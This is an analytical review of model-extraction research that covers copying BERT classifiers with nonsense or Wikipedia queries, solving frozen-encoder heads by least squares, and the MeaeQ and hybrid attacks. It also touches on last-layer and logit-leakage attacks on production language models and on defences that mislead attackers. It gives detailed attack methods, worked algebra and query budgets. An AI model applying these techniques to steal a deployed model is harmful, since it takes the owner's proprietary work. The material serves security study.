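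That argument is strongest when the attacker already has suitable text. An attacker who uses only a word list doesn't have to find any. This saves more work for MNLI, where the attacker would otherwise have to find or write pairs of related sentences, than for film reviews. The two approaches also work well together. Keskar and colleagues found that adding a few real examples to the random queries greatly improved the copy. Shafran and colleagues found that extra Wikipedia or random-word queries helped attackers with little real text but did almost nothing for those with a lot.

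Extraction is also still useful when the victim's labels are hard to get elsewhere. Shafran and colleagues give medical data as an example, and the same would hold for a classifier trained on a company's private decisions, which wouldn't be in a general-purpose model's training data. An attacker who wants to reproduce the victim's particular mistakes also has to query the victim. SST-2, MNLI, SQuAD and BoolQ are public datasets about general language skills, so results on them are weak evidence of how well random words would extract specialist knowledge.

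## Why can a model learn a real task from meaningless text, and when does this fail?

Random words have no correct label, so the copy can only learn how the victim turns words into answers. This helps on real text only if the victim processes real sentences in much the same way. The best-supported explanation is that it does, because fine-tuned classifiers rely heavily on simple cues, such as single emotive words and words that two texts share, which are also present in meaningless text.

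### How little word order matters

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT and two of its successors on a set of standard tasks. They took real examples that the classifiers got right, with equal numbers from each class, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. If a classifier relied on word order, its accuracy would drop to about 50%, the score for guessing. Instead, 84.0% of the predictions stayed correct on SST-2, and 89.4% on QNLI, where the classifier judges whether a text answers a question. One classifier labeled the film-review sentence "the film 's performances are thrilling" positive with full confidence in every order they tried.

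Pham and colleagues estimate that one word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the SST-2 development set. They estimated each word's influence by deleting it and observing how the prediction changed. If a sentiment dictionary listed the most influential word as positive, the sentence was always positive, and if it listed the word as negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time.

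Random queries also contain words that suggest a sentiment. Krishna and colleagues' victim model labelled "Treasury constant instance border. v inspiration" positive and "identifying Prior destroyers Ontario retaining singles" negative, as "inspiration" and "destroyers" would suggest. Other answers are harder to explain. The same model gave "The hamlet was established in Light" a 99.99% probability of being positive.

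For tasks with two texts, classifiers seem to rely mainly on matching words. BERT-type encoders contain attention heads, components that control how much each word's vector draws on the other words. In a QNLI classifier built on RoBERTa-base, Pham and colleagues found 15 heads out of 144 that link similar words in the two texts, regardless of word order. On examples the classifier had got right, switching off these 15 heads cut accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%. The same three heads did most of the matching in QNLI and in three other tasks, probably because all four classifiers started from the same pretrained encoder. If so, an attacker who downloads the victim's base model already has the word-matching heads.

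Classifiers evidently use word order when the task requires it, but most tasks don't. On CoLA, where the task is to spot ungrammatical sentences, shuffling the words lowered accuracy to 50.7%.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, found the same behavior on MNLI. For 98.7% of examples, at least one scrambled version gets the correct label. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they tried 100 scrambled versions of each example, and random guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. Their more relevant finding is that the models' probabilities on scrambled pairs are far from uniform. They also suggest that a model that treated scrambled sentences as meaningless might answer "neutral" every time. An attacker would learn almost nothing from such a victim, but none of the models they tested behaved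 like that.

Training can make models more sensitive to word order. The increase was large in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2023), which trained models to mark scrambled text as invalid. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to detect sentences with two swapped words and then fine-tuned it as usual. The share of SST-2 predictions that stayed the same after shuffling fell from 84.3% to 77.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy on normal sentences.

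These studies explain only part of the attack's success, because a shuffled review still contains the reviewer's words, whereas a RANDOM query was never meaningful text.

### What the query generators reveal

Krishna and colleagues compared several ways of writing MNLI queries. The table below gives the copy's accuracy on real MNLI pairs for each method; the victim scores 85.8% on the same pairs. The premise in each query is either a string of random words from MNLI's vocabulary or a real Wikipedia sentence.

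| Hypothesis | Random-word premise | Wikipedia premise |
|---|---|---|
| Generated independently of the premise | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| The premise, shuffled | 66.6 | 56.1 |
| The premise with 1 word replaced | 76.7 | 72.8 |
| The premise with 2 words replaced | 77.0 | 74.6 |
| The premise with 3 words replaced | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| The premise with 4 words replaced | 77.7 | 76.5 |

Two real, grammatical Wikipedia sentences make the worst query in the table. They share few words, so the victim almost always predicts "neutral" or "contradiction", and the copy gets hardly any examples of entailment. If the premise is shuffled, the two texts share every word and the victim mostly predicts "entailment". With three or four words replaced, the victim's predictions are balanced across the three labels, so the copy can learn which differences between the texts lead to which label.

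Grammar seems to contribute nothing here. In every row, random words from the MNLI vocabulary did better than real sentences. Choosing common words helped more. When Krishna and colleagues replaced the rare words in the Wikipedia sentences with random common ones, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 77.8%, even though the sentences made less sense. The attacker wouldn't normally have MNLI's vocabulary, but a list of common Wikipedia words is a fair substitute.

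The victim must have learned more than word overlap from MNLI, however, because the copies level off at about 80% instead of catching up with it as the number of queries grows. The copies probably miss some of what the victim does with real sentences, such as handling negation or working out who did what to whom, because it rarely affects the victim's answers to nonsense.

On SQuAD, the copy's F1 on real questions depends heavily on the form of the query questions, as the next table shows. Every query question consists of random words from the paragraph, either alone or with an opening word such as "Who" and a question mark.

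| Paragraph | Words only | With opening word and "?" |
|---|---|---|
| Real Wikipedia paragraph | 81.7 | 86.1 |
| Random words, drawn by frequency | 71.0 | 79.1 |
| Random words, drawn by frequency (SQuAD lengths) | 70.7 | 80.7 |
| Random words, drawn uniformly (SQuAD lengths) | 52.8 | 72.6 |

Starting each question with a word like "Who" or "When" and ending it with a question mark adds about 4 points with real paragraphs and 20 with paragraphs of uniformly drawn words. This is plausibly because the opening word indicates what kind of answer the victim should return, even when the rest of the question is meaningless. Drawing words by frequency instead of uniformly adds another 8 points. Most words drawn uniformly from the full vocabulary are rare, so the paragraph looks much less like English.

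Krishna and colleagues also tried the jumbled questions on SQuAD's own training paragraphs, which a real attacker would not have. Exact match was 78.1, only one point higher than with other Wikipedia paragraphs. So, at least for this victim model, keeping the training paragraphs secret does very little to prevent extraction.

### Queries on which several victims agree

The copy learns much more from some nonsense queries than from others. The evidence comes from five SQuAD victim models that Krishna and colleagues trained with different random seeds. These models agreed with each other far less on nonsense than on real questions.

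When all five victim models give the same answer to a nonsense question, that answer probably comes from something they all learned from SQuAD. If their answers all differ, the answers depend largely on the random seed, and learning to reproduce one of them doesn't help a copy answer real questions. To test this, Krishna and colleagues took a pool of queries ten times the size of the training set and sorted it by how well the victims agreed. Copies trained on the high-agreement queries consistently did better than copies trained on the same number of random or low-agreement ones, and the gap was widest when there were few queries.

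An attacker can't do this sorting directly, because the API gives access to only one victim model, not five. The attacker could instead train several copies and measure how well they agree, an approach Krishna and colleagues suggested but did not try.

Even the questions on which victim models agree seem to make little sense to people. Krishna and colleagues gave graduate students 20 WIKI questions and 20 RANDOM questions on which all five victims had agreed, along with 20 real SQuAD questions. Three people answered each set. They exactly matched the victims' answer on 23% of the WIKI questions and 22% of the RANDOM ones, and the reference answer on 77% of the SQuAD questions. In interviews, the students said they had picked names or phrases by looking for words shared by the question and the paragraph.

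So people also fall back on word overlap, but they usually end up with a different answer. On the RANDOM questions, two students gave exactly the same answer 20% of the time, about as often as they matched the victims. The five victims share some way of choosing an answer that people mostly don't see. With only 20 questions per set, the percentages are rough, but the difference from real questions is far too large to be explained by chance.

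### Does the encoder place nonsense near real text?

Another explanation is that the public encoder may give nonsense and real sentences similar vectors, so training the copy on one should carry over to the other. To test this, Keskar and colleagues used RoBERTa, before any fine-tuning, to compute embeddings for 1,000 real MNLI examples and 1,000 gibberish ones. They then measured the distance from each to the nearest example in the MNLI training data. The two sets of distances overlapped. They conclude that real text and gibberish are hard to tell apart by their embeddings alone, and that gibberish imitates real input well enough for the copy to learn from it.

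The comparison supports much less than that. The overlap is shown only as a histogram, with no figure for its size. Each embedding is also reduced to its distance from its nearest neighbour, and two groups of points can be equally far from the training data in quite different directions. The inner product, used here to measure distance, depends on the length of the vectors as well as their direction.

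There is also direct evidence against the conclusion. To detect attacks, Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real inputs from WIKI queries using only the victim's last-layer vectors. It was right 99.2% of the time on MNLI and 98.8% on SQuAD, and did about as well on RANDOM queries, which it had not trained on. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because this encoder was a fine-tuned BERT rather than a RoBERTa that had not been fine-tuned. But the classifier's accuracy shows that a fine-tuned encoder represents nonsense and real text differently.

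A weaker version of the idea is still possible. The vectors for real text and nonsense may differ in some ways but represent the features that decide the answer, such as emotive words or overlap, in the same way. The head could then treat both kinds of text alike. This would fit the finding that copies without a pretrained encoder learn far less from the same queries, but none of these studies measured it.

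### Where the attack breaks down

Extraction failed most severely when Keskar and colleagues used words from COVID-19 papers, such as "influenza", "RNA" and "respiratory", in their queries. Their MNLI copy's accuracy fell to about a third, from 78.6% with Wikipedia words. They conclude that extraction is unlikely to work if the queries come from a different domain than the victim's training data.

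That may be right, but the size of the fall is puzzling. Two texts that differ in three words overlap equally whether they are about television or viruses, so word overlap, the cue that works best on MNLI, should still have been available. When Krishna and colleagues changed the vocabulary in their generator tests, accuracy moved by only a few points. The victim might have given nearly all the COVID-19 queries the same label, or the copy's training might have gone wrong. Keskar and colleagues don't report the proportion of queries given each label, which would help distinguish these explanations.

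BoolQ is the other clear failure of random words. Krishna and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why training did not converge there. A yes or no carries little information about such a complicated task, and the victim is not very accurate. Extraction works on SST-2, which also has only two answers, so the number of answers can't be the whole problem. It probably matters more that no single word or overlap between texts is enough to answer a BoolQ question, so a jumbled question about a jumbled paragraph has little in common with the real task. The victim can still assign a high probability to its answer, and gave one such query a 99.58% probability of "yes".

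Real, fluent text can also fail if it comes from the wrong domain and the query budget is small. He et al. copied a classifier that sorts blog posts into ten topics with 97.1% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of the copies.

| Budget | Queries | News articles | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1x | about 710 | 18.0 | 36.8 |
| 0.5x | about 3,550 | 32.9 | 84.6 |
| 1x | 7,098 | 83.1 | 88.2 |
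| 5x | about 35,500 | 87.6 | 92.8 |

With news articles as queries, the copy is nearly useless when the query budget is half the training set size and quite good when it equals the full size. With reviews, a similar jump happens at a smaller budget. Using text from the wrong domain therefore seems to raise the number of queries the attacker needs before the copy learns much, and to lower its score by a few points after that.

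The other three victim models tested by He and colleagues show no such collapse. The copy of a news-topic classifier lost less than three points at 0.1x when the queries were reviews instead of news. But 0.1x meant about 11,200 queries for that victim, and the copy had only four topics to learn. The blog result therefore reflects few queries and many classes as well as a distant domain.

Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, report almost the same figures, but the two papers share authors and most of their results, so this isn't independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues also measure what share of the words in each task's test set occur in the queries. For all four victims, the query source with the higher share also gave the better copy at 1x. But the difference in share is a poor predictor of how much the copies differ in accuracy. For blog posts, reviews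 covered 47.2% of the words and news 44.8%, yet accuracy at 0.5x differed by more than 50 points.

### Choosing better queries

If relevance and a balanced mix of labels make queries useful, an attacker can look for both. The MeaeQ method of Dai and colleagues does this by searching Wikipedia for sentences related to the task and sending a varied selection of them. For a film-review classifier, it finds sentences such as one reporting that Roger Ebert gave a film four stars out of four. The table compares MeaeQ with random Wikipedia sentences and with uncertainty sampling, which in each round sends the sentences for which the current copy's predictions are least certain. The figures are agreement with the victim, averaged over ten runs with hard labels.

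| Victim | Queries | Random | Uncertainty sampling | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2 | 53.2 | 75.8 |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| SST-2 | 536 | 78.6 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| IMDB film reviews | 120 | 53.4 | 56.3 | 65.3 |
| IMDB film reviews | 320 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 79.9 |
| News topics | 360 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| News topics | 960 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 |

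MeaeQ improves on random sentences most for hate speech, which is rare in Wikipedia. A copy trained on 191 random sentences had 50.0% accuracy in all ten runs, presumably because it gave every input the same label. MeaeQ helps least with news topics, since a random Wikipedia sentence often reads like news. Its advantage also shrinks as the query budget grows.

On SST-2, the MeaeQ copy reached 84.8% accuracy with 536 queries, while the RANDOM copy of Krishna and colleagues reached 75.9% with about 6,700. The MeaeQ experiment used a smaller BERT, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

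Text from the right domain works even better. When Dai and colleagues queried the IMDB victim with 320 random reviews from its own training set, agreement rose to 84.7%. With 320 random sentences from SST-2, which is also about films, agreement was 76.5%, slightly lower than MeaeQ achieved with Wikipedia.

The method also worked on a chat model. Dai and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to label sentences as hate speech or not, and trained a RoBERTa-large copy on about 1,530 of its answers. In the best of ten runs, the copy's labels matched GPT-3.5 Turbo's 85.4% of the time when the queries came from MeaeQ, and 59.8% when they were random Wikipedia sentences.

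Newer attacks generate their queries instead of searching for them. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) attacks image classifiers and assumes that the attacker knows the class names. A language model writes varied descriptions of each class, and an image generator turns them into pictures. With 10,000 such queries and the same base model as the victim, the copies reached 75.4% to 93.7% accuracy on the five tasks used to compare methods. Real photographs chosen by the older Knockoff Nets attack did worse on every task except food photographs, where *StolenLoRA* reached 79.0%. An attack that trains its own image generator without any data, which is closer to querying with random words, never exceeded 3% accuracy.

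Wang and colleagues also tried a selective version. Each generated picture comes with an intended class, so the attacker can train a first copy without querying the victim. They then query the victim only about pictures for which the copy has low confidence or predicts a class other than the intended one. When attacker and victim shared a base model, this helped on three tasks and hurt on two. On flowers, it lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 87.5%.

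Choosing queries based on earlier replies can also make the attacker easy to mislead. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, studied an attack on GPT-4.1 that picks out terms from each reply and then asks about the ones least familiar to the attacker's copy. With 500 queries, a copy based on Llama-3.1-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 62.3% of questions from the medical test MedQA, though some of that agreement must come from Llama's earlier training. Dai and Dong then had the API add mentions of obsolete medical ideas to its replies. The attacker used about three quarters of the queries on these ideas, and agreement fell to 54.1%. When the attacker chose queries at random, the same additions reduced agreement by only 3.8 points.

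## How few queries are enough if the victim left the public encoder unchanged?

The BERT victims so far all had fine-tuned encoders. If the owner leaves the encoder frozen and trains only the head, the attacker can compute every embedding with the public model and solve for the head algebraically. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) showed in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* that 769 queries are enough to copy a frozen BERT-base sentiment classifier so closely that the copy and the victim gave the same answer on every test input. They call the setting "grey-box" because the attacker knows the encoder but not the head.

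Training with a frozen encoder takes little compute because the owner needs to run the encoder only once on each training text. The design is still in use. *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026) classifies statements from accident reports by testing three classifiers on top of a frozen encoder. One of them is multinomial logistic regression, which is equivalent to a linear head followed by softmax.

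### Turning the replies into linear equations

Let y be the embedding of a query. The head's score for answer k is

z_k = a_k · y + b_k

Here a_k is that answer's row of H weights, and b_k is an offset, a constant that BERT classifiers usually add to each score. Softmax then gives the probability p_k = exp(z_k) / S, where S is the sum of exp(z_j) over all the answers. Taking logarithms gives

ln p_k = z_k − ln S

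S depends on every weight in the head in a complicated way, but it is the same for all the answers. Subtracting the log-probability of answer 1 therefore removes it:

ln p_k − ln p₁ = z_k − z₁ = (a_k − a₁) · y + (b_k − b₁)

The attacker can calculate the left side from the API's reply and get y by running the public encoder on the same text. The remaining unknowns are H weight differences and one offset difference. Each query gives one linear equation in these H + 1 unknowns, so H + 1 queries are enough if their equations are independent.

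The number of queries needed doesn't grow with the number of possible answers, K, because each reply supplies one equation for each of the K − 1 sets of unknowns.

With two classes, this is the attack Tramèr and colleagues used on logistic regression, with the embedding in place of the input features. With more than two, they treated the equations as non-linear and fitted a model to the replies by numerical optimisation. They used 530 queries, one per unknown, to perfectly copy a five-class softmax classifier with 105 input features. If the attacker instead takes differences between log-probabilities, the equations become linear, and 106 queries would in principle be enough.

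The attacker can learn only the differences between the rows of the head's weights, because adding the same vector to every row shifts all of an input's scores by the same amount, which softmax cancels out. The copied head still gives the same probabilities as the victim's on every input.

The attack needs soft labels. A hard label shows only which score was highest, so it gives the attacker an inequality instead of an equation.

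### A case small enough to solve by hand

Suppose the encoder produces embeddings of just two numbers and the possible answers are positive and negative. The attacker sends three queries:

| Embedding | Probability of "positive" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.818 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0.622 | 0.5 |

The log-odds are the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". Writing w₁ and w₂ for the differences in weights and β for the difference in offsets, the equations are

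w₁ + β = 1.5

w₂ + β = −0.5

w₁ + w₂ + β = 0.5

Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves β = 0.5, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The attacker can now predict the victim's reply to any other text. An embedding of (0, 2), for example, gives log-odds of −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, or an 18.2% probability of "positive".

The victim's real weights might be (3, 1) for "positive" and (2, 2) for "negative", or (1, −1) and (0, 0). The difference is (1, −1) either way, so an attacker cannot distinguish these heads with any query.

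If the third query's embedding were (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the other two, its equation would be the average of theirs and infinitely many heads would fit. An embedding of (0.51, 0.5) would work in theory, but the result would be very sensitive to rounding. If the API rounded its probabilities to two decimals, the attacker would calculate β = 3.9 instead of 0.5. With the original third query, (1, 1), the same rounding would give β = 0.54.

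### From three queries to 769

BERT-base has H = 768, so a two-way head has 769 unknowns. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also attacked BERT-small, which has four layers and H = 512, giving 513 unknowns. They prove that vectors drawn uniformly at random from a cube are linearly independent with probability 1, so almost any H + 1 of them would be enough.

Embeddings of real text are not spread so evenly, and computers round numbers, so the attacker sends more queries than there are unknowns and uses least squares to find the head with the smallest total squared error over all the equations. The core of the attack took 20 lines of code.

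Embeddings may not use all H dimensions. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found that the vectors inside the language model GPT-2 Small fill only 757 of their 768 dimensions. If a frozen encoder behaves like this, the attacker can't recover the head's weights in the unused directions, but those weights don't affect the output for any text, so the copy still gives the same answers.

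The extra queries also let the attacker check whether the encoder is frozen. One head fits all the equations, up to rounding error, if it is, but no head fits them well if the owner has fine-tuned the encoder.

### Exact copies of weak classifiers

For all four victims with frozen encoders, the copy gave the same answer as the victim on every example in the task's validation set, as the table shows. The last two columns compare each victim's accuracy with that of a model whose encoder Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also fine-tuned.

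| Task | Base model | Queries | Agreement | Accuracy, frozen victim | Accuracy, fine-tuned victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT-base | 769 | 100% | 75% | 91% |
| SST-2 | BERT-small | 513 | 100% | 70% | 87% |
| MNLI | BERT-base | 1,536 | 100% | 43% | 83% |
| MNLI | BERT-small | 1,024 | 100% | 45% | 77% |

(The paper's own table prints 1,024 queries for BERT-base on MNLI and 1,536 for BERT-small, and describes both as 2H. The two numbers must be swapped, since 2 × 768 is 1,536, and the text of the paper gives that figure for BERT-base.)

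In exact arithmetic, H + 1 queries would also be enough for MNLI. The paper doesn't explain why these attacks used twice as many, but rounding errors are a likely reason.

These victims are hardly worth stealing. Guessing gives about 50% on SST-2 and 33% on MNLI, so the frozen MNLI classifiers had learned very little. But the algebra works the same way regardless of the head's accuracy, so the question is whether a frozen classifier with a linear head can be much more accurate than these.

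It probably can, because the heads seem to have had too little training. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained them for three passes over the data at a learning rate, or step size, of 2 × 10⁻⁵. That rate is normal for fine-tuning a whole BERT model but very low for training a new head alone. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) trained linear heads on frozen encoders at 10⁻³, 50 times higher, for 90 passes on SST-2 and 15 on MNLI.

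When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used the same algebra to attack fine-tuned victims, their best copy reached 79% accuracy, four points above the best frozen victim. That copy was also a frozen public encoder with a linear head, so a better head existed than the one the frozen victim's training had found.

A classifier built on a frozen encoder can be very accurate if the network on top is larger. In *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019) reached 93.0% on SST-2 and 84.6% on MNLI with a frozen BERT-base, compared with 93.5% and 84.6% for full fine-tuning. But they fed vectors from all of BERT's layers into a sizeable task-specific network. The algebraic attack doesn't work on such a model, because the attacker knows what goes into the private network but not what reaches its last layer.

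Freezing the encoder and training only a linear head usually lowers accuracy somewhat. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), linear heads on frozen Qwen3 language models did worse on every benchmark than a model fine-tuned end to end. So the frozen classifiers that are easiest to copy exactly also tend to be less accurate than fine-tuned ones.

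### What the known encoder adds

Related attacks can recover the last layer of a language model whose encoder is secret. This layer is also linear, but it gives a score to every token (word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. There are tens of thousands of tokens, while the hidden vector that goes into the layer has perhaps a few thousand numbers. So once an attacker has collected as many full lists of scores as there are numbers in the hidden vector, each new list is a combination of earlier ones.

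Carlini and colleagues used this to recover the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

They describe their method as quite similar to that of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, but it leaves much more undetermined because the attacker doesn't know the hidden vectors. The recovered weights are correct only up to multiplication by an unknown H × H matrix, since the last layer could undo any rotation or stretching of the vectors without changing the scores. When the encoder is public, the attacker knows the vectors, so only the common shift remains undetermined.

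An attacker extracting a text classifier needs the encoder. A sentiment classifier's two probabilities add up to 1, so each reply contains only one independent number. That is too little to show a pattern across scores that the attacker could exploit, and without the encoder's embeddings the attacker has no equations to solve.

*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) describes how even the common shift can leak from some language models. Some APIs let customers add a bias to the score of any token. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and in the standard 32-bit format the gaps between neighbouring numbers double at each power of two. Suppose two tokens have scores of either 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875. Softmax gives the same probabilities in both cases, but the cases differ after a customer adds 2 to the first score and very slightly more than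 4 to the second. In the first case, both sums round to 32 and the tokens tie. In the second, the sums stay below 32, where the gaps are smaller, and the second token wins. With at most 52 such queries, Chen and Gong can recover two original scores exactly if they know roughly what range the scores lie in. Someone copying a classifier doesn't need this, since the shift never affects the classifier's answers.

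Recovering the layers below the last one is much harder. In one of the small artificial networks that Khilar (2026) studied in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a lower layer could change without affecting any output. No query could reveal those weights, but an attacker doesn't need them. For BERT, the more serious obstacle is that the lower layers, which fine-tuning changes, are non-linear, so the replies don't give linear equations for their weights.

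### When the owner has fine-tuned the encoder

Against a fine-tuned victim, the attacker can still use the algebraic attack as an approximation. The victim's log-odds now depend on embeddings that the attacker can't compute, so the attacker puts the public encoder's embeddings into the equations instead and uses least squares to find the linear head that best fits the victim's replies. The copy is this head on top of the unchanged public encoder.

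To test how quickly extraction gets worse as the encoder changes, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained victims with encoder learning rates from 0 to 2 × 10⁻⁵ while keeping the head's learning rate fixed. At 0, the encoder is frozen and the copy agrees with the victim 100% of the time. As the rate rises, the victim becomes more accurate and agreement falls. The copy's accuracy rises slightly at first, because it is copying a better victim, and then falls.

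At the highest rate, the BERT-base copy agreed with its victim on 83% of SST-2 examples after 1,821 queries, and the BERT-small copy on 79%. On MNLI, agreement was 44% for both after about 3,500 queries. Going beyond 2H queries helped little, as one would expect, since more equations can't correct wrong embeddings.

The gap between the tasks probably arises because the public embeddings already partly separate positive sentences from negative ones, but contain much less that a linear head can use to tell whether one sentence follows from another. The frozen MNLI victim's 43% accuracy also suggests this, although its head may have been poorly trained.

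These attacks used real queries from the SST-2 and MNLI test sets, which were not part of the victims' training data. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also tried random strings. The table gives the agreement between the copy and the fine-tuned victim after 2H queries.

| Victim | Real queries, tested on real text | Real queries, tested on random text | Random queries, tested on real text | Random queries, tested on random text |
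|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 81% | 89% | 63% | 90% |
| SST-2, BERT-small | 74% | 76% | 67% | 86% |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 41% | 21% | 36% | 74% |
| MNLI, BERT-small | 48% | 39% | 33% | 88% |

If the encoder is frozen, the kind of query shouldn't matter, because the same equation holds for all text. If the owner has fine-tuned it, least squares can only find a head that fits the queries reasonably well, and that head may fit other text badly. Copies made with random queries match the victim on most random text but much less often on real sentences. For the BERT-base copy for SST-2, agreement drops from 90% to 63%.

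On MNLI, copies trained on random queries did no better, or barely better, than guessing on real pairs. The victims may have given most random pairs the same label. If so, a copy could score well on random text just by repeating that label. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues don't mention anything like the three-word replacement rule that gave Krishna and colleagues balanced labels.

### Training a copy and then solving for its head

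Since the public encoder is a poor stand-in for a fine-tuned one, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also combined the two kinds of attack:

1. Train a copy on the victim's soft labels, as Krishna and colleagues did. This moves the copy's encoder closer to the victim's.
2. Run the same queries through the copy's encoder to get new embeddings.
3. Solve for a head by least squares, using these embeddings and the stored replies.
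4. Replace the copy's trained head with the new one.

This hybrid attack needs no further queries and little extra computation. The tests used SST-2, MNLI and AG News (a dataset of news articles on four topics), with six base models and WIKI queries. The two query budgets were 2H and a tenth of the victim's training set size. The table shows accuracy for BERT-base, with agreement in brackets.

| Task | Victim | Queries | Learning-based copy | Hybrid copy |
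|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 1,536 | 87.3 (91.6) | 85.0 (85.9) |
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 6,734 | 88.5 (93.3) | 88.6 (92.5) |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 1,536 | 37.5 (38.1) | 36.6 (37.3) |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 39,270 | 70.6 (75.2) | 70.2 (74.7) |
| AG News | 95.5 | 1,536 | 87.6 (88.9) | 86.4 (87.6) |
| AG News | 95.5 | 12,000 | 89.7 (91.3) | 90.5 (92.4) |

At the larger budget, the hybrid copy was more accurate in 16 of the 18 combinations of task and base model, equally accurate in one and less accurate in the other. The average gain was only 0.7 points. The largest gain was on MNLI with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.3% and agreement from 65.4% to 69.4%. For BERT-base, the gain on SST-2 amounted to about one sentence out of 872, and agreement fell.

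At 2H queries, the hybrid copy was less accurate in 10 of the 18 combinations. In the worst case, the accuracy of a RoBERTa-based AG News copy fell from 90.1% to 81.1%. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues suggest that the copy's encoder is still too different from the victim's. Another likely problem is that 2H queries give only about two equations per unknown, so least squares can fit errors that don't carry over to new text.

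The paper attributes the gains at larger budgets to the two methods' different goals. Ordinary training includes a penalty that keeps the head's weights small, while least squares only fits the victim's log-probabilities. The trained heads also had only three passes over the data at a low learning rate, much like the frozen victims' heads. Training them longer might have brought some of the same improvement, but the paper does not include that comparison.

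### Does algebra save queries on fine-tuned victims?

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues write that the algebraic attack needs "orders of magnitude fewer queries" than the best learning-based attacks, even for some fine-tuned victims. As an example, they compare their 1,821 queries on SST-2 with the 67,349 that Krishna and colleagues used.

That is 37 times fewer, but the copy is much worse, with 83% agreement instead of 93% to 95%. A learning-based attack can also beat 83% with far fewer than 67,349 queries. In the hybrid experiments, ordinary training on 1,536 WIKI queries gave 91.6% agreement and 87.3% accuracy. That is almost nine points more agreement than the algebraic attack achieved, with fewer queries and without any real film reviews.

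The two results come from different victims, with 92.4% and about 91% accuracy, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Training also did better than algebra on BERT-small, reaching 81.9% agreement with 1,024 queries, while algebra reached 79% with 1,821.

On MNLI, neither attack works with 1,536 queries. For BERT-base, agreement was 38.1% for the learning-based attack with WIKI queries and 41% for the algebraic attack with real pairs, both close to guessing. With more queries, the algebraic attack levels off at about 44%, while the learning-based copy reaches 75.2% agreement and 70.6% accuracy with 39,270 queries. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested no query counts in between, so it isn't clear how many queries a useful MNLI copy needs.

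The algebraic attack therefore saves queries only if the encoder is frozen, and even then the saving may not come from the algebra. An attacker who knows that the encoder is frozen could freeze it in the copy and train only the head. With 769 independent embeddings, only the victim's head, apart from the common shift, minimises the soft-label loss on every query, so training would approach the same solution as the algebra, but more slowly. The paper's learning-based results all come from fine-tuned victims, so they don't show how many queries this simpler attack would need in practice.

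## Does the attacker need the same base model as the victim?

The algebraic attack requires the victim's own encoder, but the attacker can instead train a copy from any text model, even one with random weights, using the victim's answers.

An attacker who uses BERT to copy a BERT classifier has three advantages: the attacker's base model is pretrained, it is fairly strong, and it is the one the victim started from. Experiments with other base models help to separate these advantages. Using any pretrained model saves by far the most queries, and using a strong one saves more. If the owner fine-tuned the encoder, using the victim's base model usually adds no more than about three points of accuracy, but it makes the copy's weaknesses much more like the victim's.

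### Copying without a pretrained encoder

Krishna and colleagues copied their BERT-large SQuAD victim with QANet, a question-answering network whose 1.3 million weights start out random. They ran QANet with and without GloVe, a public set of word vectors. They also tried XLNet-large, a pretrained language model that does better than BERT-large on many tasks. The table gives F1 on real SQuAD questions.

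| Training questions | Training answers | QANet, no GloVe | QANet with GloVe | BERT-large | XLNet-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Correct | 70.6 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| Real | Victim's | 70.3 | 79.5 | – | – |
| WIKI | Victim's | 54.0 | 58.9 | 86.1 | 89.2 |
| RANDOM | Victim's | 43.2 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 80.9 |

The nonsense questions cause QANet's problem, since it learns as well from the victim's answers to real questions as from the correct ones. Switching from real questions to WIKI queries lowers QANet's score by about 21 points and BERT-large's by only 4.5. QANet has to learn from the queries how English words relate to each other, and jumbled questions are poor material for that, whereas BERT already learned this in pretraining.

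BERT-large reached 72.4 F1 with WIKI queries and 60.6 with RANDOM queries, beating QANet's full-budget scores with a tenth as many queries. On SQuAD, the pretrained model therefore cut the number of queries needed more than tenfold. The factor could be far larger, because Krishna and colleagues tested no budget below 0.1x for BERT, and QANet might never reach 72.4 with WIKI queries.

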